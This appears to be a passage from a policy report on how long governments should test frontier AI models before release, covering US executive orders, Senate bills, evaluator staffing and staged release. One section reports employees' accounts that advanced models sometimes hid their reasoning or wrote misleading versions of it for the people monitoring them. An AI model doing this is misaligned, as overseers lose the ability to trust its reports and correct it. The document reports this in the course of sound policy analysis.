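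OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. Calendar time can be a poor measure of effort, since software can now run more test conversations in a day than a team of people could hold in a year. But a human expert still needs time to notice something odd, think about it and try again.

Outside evaluators have also had little time. METR had about three weeks with o3 and the smaller o4-mini, and about four weeks with GPT-5. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. In three days, an evaluator can run tests it has already prepared, but it has little chance to write new ones in response to what it finds.

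### The American dispute over review length

Most of the argument in Washington has been about how many days the government should have a model. In May 2026 the White House drafted an order that would have let developers give the government a model for up to 90 days. According to KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, some of the companies involved wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days. President Trump called off the signing hours before it was due.

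Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* published the full draft order and relayed reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had taken the industry's objections to Trump the night before. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might later become compulsory. Conservatives were divided. Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had urged Trump to sign.

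The order Trump signed on June 2 cut the period to 30 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Sacks secured the shorter period and the voluntary design, while others pushed to make the tests compulsory. Like the draft, the order counts the days before release to "other trusted partners", so the public may wait longer than 30 days, although the government's head start over those partners is at most 30 days.

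Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has proposed two bills that would require developers to give the government access to their models. The earlier bill would give the National Security Agency at least 21 days with a model before release, but would not require the agency's approval or make the developer fix anything, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board could set enforceable standards and would have at least 45 days with a model.

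On September 29 Warner asked the Senate to pass the later bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected.

| Proposal | Time with the model | Must the developer take part? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some companies' preference, May 2026 | About 14 days | No |
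| Draft order, May 2026 | At most 90 days | No |
| Signed order, June 2026 | At most 30 days | No |
| Warner's earlier bill | At least 21 days | Yes |
| Warner's later bill, September 2026 | At least 45 days | Yes |

Whether a testing period is a maximum or a minimum matters more than its length. The 90-day draft sets a maximum, so a developer could comply by handing over its model for three days, whereas Warner's 21 days would be a minimum. The signed order's 30 days is close to the three or four weeks that METR had with OpenAI's models, so it would not necessarily lengthen testing.

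None of these periods is based on a stated calculation of what testers could find in that time. Thirty days is probably enough for prepared tests of hacking skill, which is what the order is mainly about. But the GPT-4 tester's experience suggests that experts may still be discovering dangerous capabilities after twice that time. Even 90 days is half the six months that drug regulators want for medicines in long-term use.

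### When the reviewer runs out of time

A fixed review period also needs a rule for late reviews. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed mandatory CAISI evaluations for the most capable models, to begin once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. Under the proposal, CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed its deadline for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

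The Institute for Security and Technology objects that such a rule binds developers least when CAISI is busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. OpenAI's rule has a sensible purpose, because without it an underfunded agency could hold up every new model indefinitely. A short extension would keep most of that protection while giving CAISI a chance to finish, but it would need a firm limit to prevent indefinite delay.

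Suppose CAISI has two teams and each review occupies one team for 30 days, so it can complete about 24 reviews a year. If five developers each release six models that year, six of the 30 models would be released without a finished review. Lengthening each review to 45 days would make the reviews more thorough, but the same teams could complete only about 16, leaving 14 models unreviewed. A longer review period without more staff could therefore make the public less safe.

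Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for reliable and systematic assessments. He wants at least $100 million a year, the amount in the original draft of the Great American AI Act. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that even at $100 million the main difficulty would be hiring, because CAISI needs people who could earn far more at the companies they would be testing. Secure computers for classified work would also be expensive, while computing for the tests is comparatively cheap.

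The government seems to have become more capable of testing AI models. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* quotes a former official who said that companies did "a lot of hand holding" in earlier evaluations, and that agencies now felt ready to test models on their own. But CAISI has had an unsettled year. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* notes that one director, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job after four days.

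Better evaluators can reduce both delay and risk. If a month's test in the original example found the flaw 80% of the time instead of 40%, the first month would avert 4.0 and the second only 0.8. The developer could then release after one clean month instead of two, with a 1.0% chance of a remaining flaw instead of 1.9%. If a month's delay costs about $1 billion, an extra $85 million a year for CAISI would pay for itself if it shortened one review a year by three days.

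### Competition with China and the case for compulsory vetting

Trump said he cancelled the May order because "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and he did not want to endanger that lead. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* suggests that a period longer than 30 days might have seemed too burdensome for such a competitive industry. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that a review could also delay access to new capabilities for companies that depend on frontier models.

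The argument about China is serious, but it is easy to overstate how far a review would set the country back. If every model waits 30 days and its developer keeps working in the meantime, each release comes 30 days later than it otherwise would. The delays do not add up, so after ten models the country is still only 30 days behind, which is about a sixth of a six-month lead. The setback would be larger if developers needed the revenue from one model to pay for the next, or if a review forced them to stop work.

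How much a delay matters also depends on what the United States wants its AI lead for. The developer and the government can both use a model during a review, so the country keeps the capability, but businesses and researchers more widely have to wait for it. If a rushed release gave hackers a powerful tool, some of the benefits would go to America's adversaries.

Cruz also raised China, but his objections to Warner's bill were mostly about power and procedure, and someone could share them all and still want compulsory tests. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he thought the bill gave too much authority to the safety board and the Commerce Department, wanted a role for independent judges, and said federal standards must also address the growing patchwork of state laws. He was working on his own catastrophic-risk bill with colleagues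 from both parties.

Supporters of Warner's bill replied that companies have too much to gain from speed. Senator Brian Schatz asked whether firms approaching some of the largest stock-market flotations in history would restrain themselves voluntarily. This is the same gap between private and public costs as in the rival example, and good intentions do not close it. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, also called for compulsory testing on the day Cruz objected.

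Sexton, who writes for the centre-left think tank Third Way, argues that the present system is already slow and unpredictable. He cites the export-control directive of June 12, which in effect suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. The government issued it without a systematic evaluation, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. A known 45-day review might well harm a developer less than the constant risk of a sudden ban.

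Sexton admits that government agencies can take years over decisions while AI companies release models every few months. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, proposes competition as the remedy. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose among licensed private verifiers, and a slow or incompetent one would lose business. But developers would also be tempted to choose a lenient verifier, and to outsiders, an excellent verifier's quick review may look much like a careless one's. The threat of losing a licence would help only if the government could tell careful verifiers from careless ones.

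*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 specialists on 27 safety measures. Depending on the type of risk, 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits before deployment would reduce it, and 98% thought such audits technically feasible. Support for incident reporting was slightly higher, at 70% to 91%.

The survey is less useful on the question of speed. Experts had to assume that each measure was legally required, well executed and competently supervised, which critics of compulsory vetting doubt. The reported ratings cover effectiveness and feasibility, not whether an audit would be worth a month's delay. Only 7.9% of respondents, or about six people, worked in industry, where the drawbacks of delay are most visible.

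#### Doubts inside the companies

By November 2026, some people in the industry thought more time would not solve the problem. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

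The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If so, the chance of finding a flaw in another month of testing may be falling just as the possible harm grows. A small d makes further testing look pointless under the stopping rule, and a developer who followed the rule mechanically would release the model. But the rule assumes that the model's benefits justify the remaining risk. If a flaw is likely, L is very large and the tests cannot find the flaw, the sensible choice is to hold the model back until someone invents a better test.

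Several of the anonymous employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. These employees know more about the unreleased models than almost anyone outside the companies, but they are not a random sample, because those who worry most have the most reason to talk to a journalist. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the start of training for one recent model to improve security.

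One option under discussion was to use future frontier models only internally. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The public would lose most of the benefits and still be exposed to accidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

### Staged release in practice

Staged release is a compromise between waiting and releasing to everyone. Suppose the developer in the original example has completed two clean months and gives the model to selected partners for the third. If the partners enjoy 30% of the benefits, the delay forgoes only 0.7 in benefits. Suppose also that their use exposes the world to only 5% of the harm and reveals a flaw half the time. If a flaw exists, the expected harm falls from 100 to 52.5, made up of 5 during the trial and half of the remaining 95 afterwards. With a 1.9% chance of a flaw, the trial averts about 0.9 in expected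 harm. This exceeds the benefits lost, so a third month is worthwhile with partners, although it was not in the laboratory.

Anthropic did something like this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. It announced the model in April 2026 but gave access only to a small group of trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that on June 2 Anthropic said it had added another 150 organisations.

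The danger from hacking was mostly well understood, and defenders needed time to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. This approach meant the partners could make those repairs during the delay before public release, which further laboratory tests would not have allowed, so the delay had a benefit as well as a drawback. The approach's success would depend on how quickly organisations fixed the flaws they found, because attackers can also use a list of unrepaired flaws.

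Partners can also reveal rare failures. If 200 organisations each sent 5,000 prompts a day, they would send 60 million in two months. If none of those prompts led to a recognised failure, the rule of three would rule out a failure rate above about one in 20 million for that kind of use. Few developers could get as much realistic evidence from experts writing prompts by hand.

The same evidence would be a poor guide to how the general public would use the model. A bank's security engineers are unlikely to ask for help with a poison or talk to the model every night for a year. The developer would need a further stage with ordinary users to look for emotional dependence or misuse by strangers.

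The choice of partners gives large companies a head start over smaller competitors, and the organisations with the weakest defences may be served last. The June order tries to address this by directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It also lets the government help select partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that vague selection rules could be used against companies in conflict with the administration.

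A staged release also needs a rule for moving between stages. A developer could state beforehand how many uses it will observe, which failures would stop the expansion, and who decides. The suspension of Fable 5 shows how abruptly access can end without such an agreed rule.
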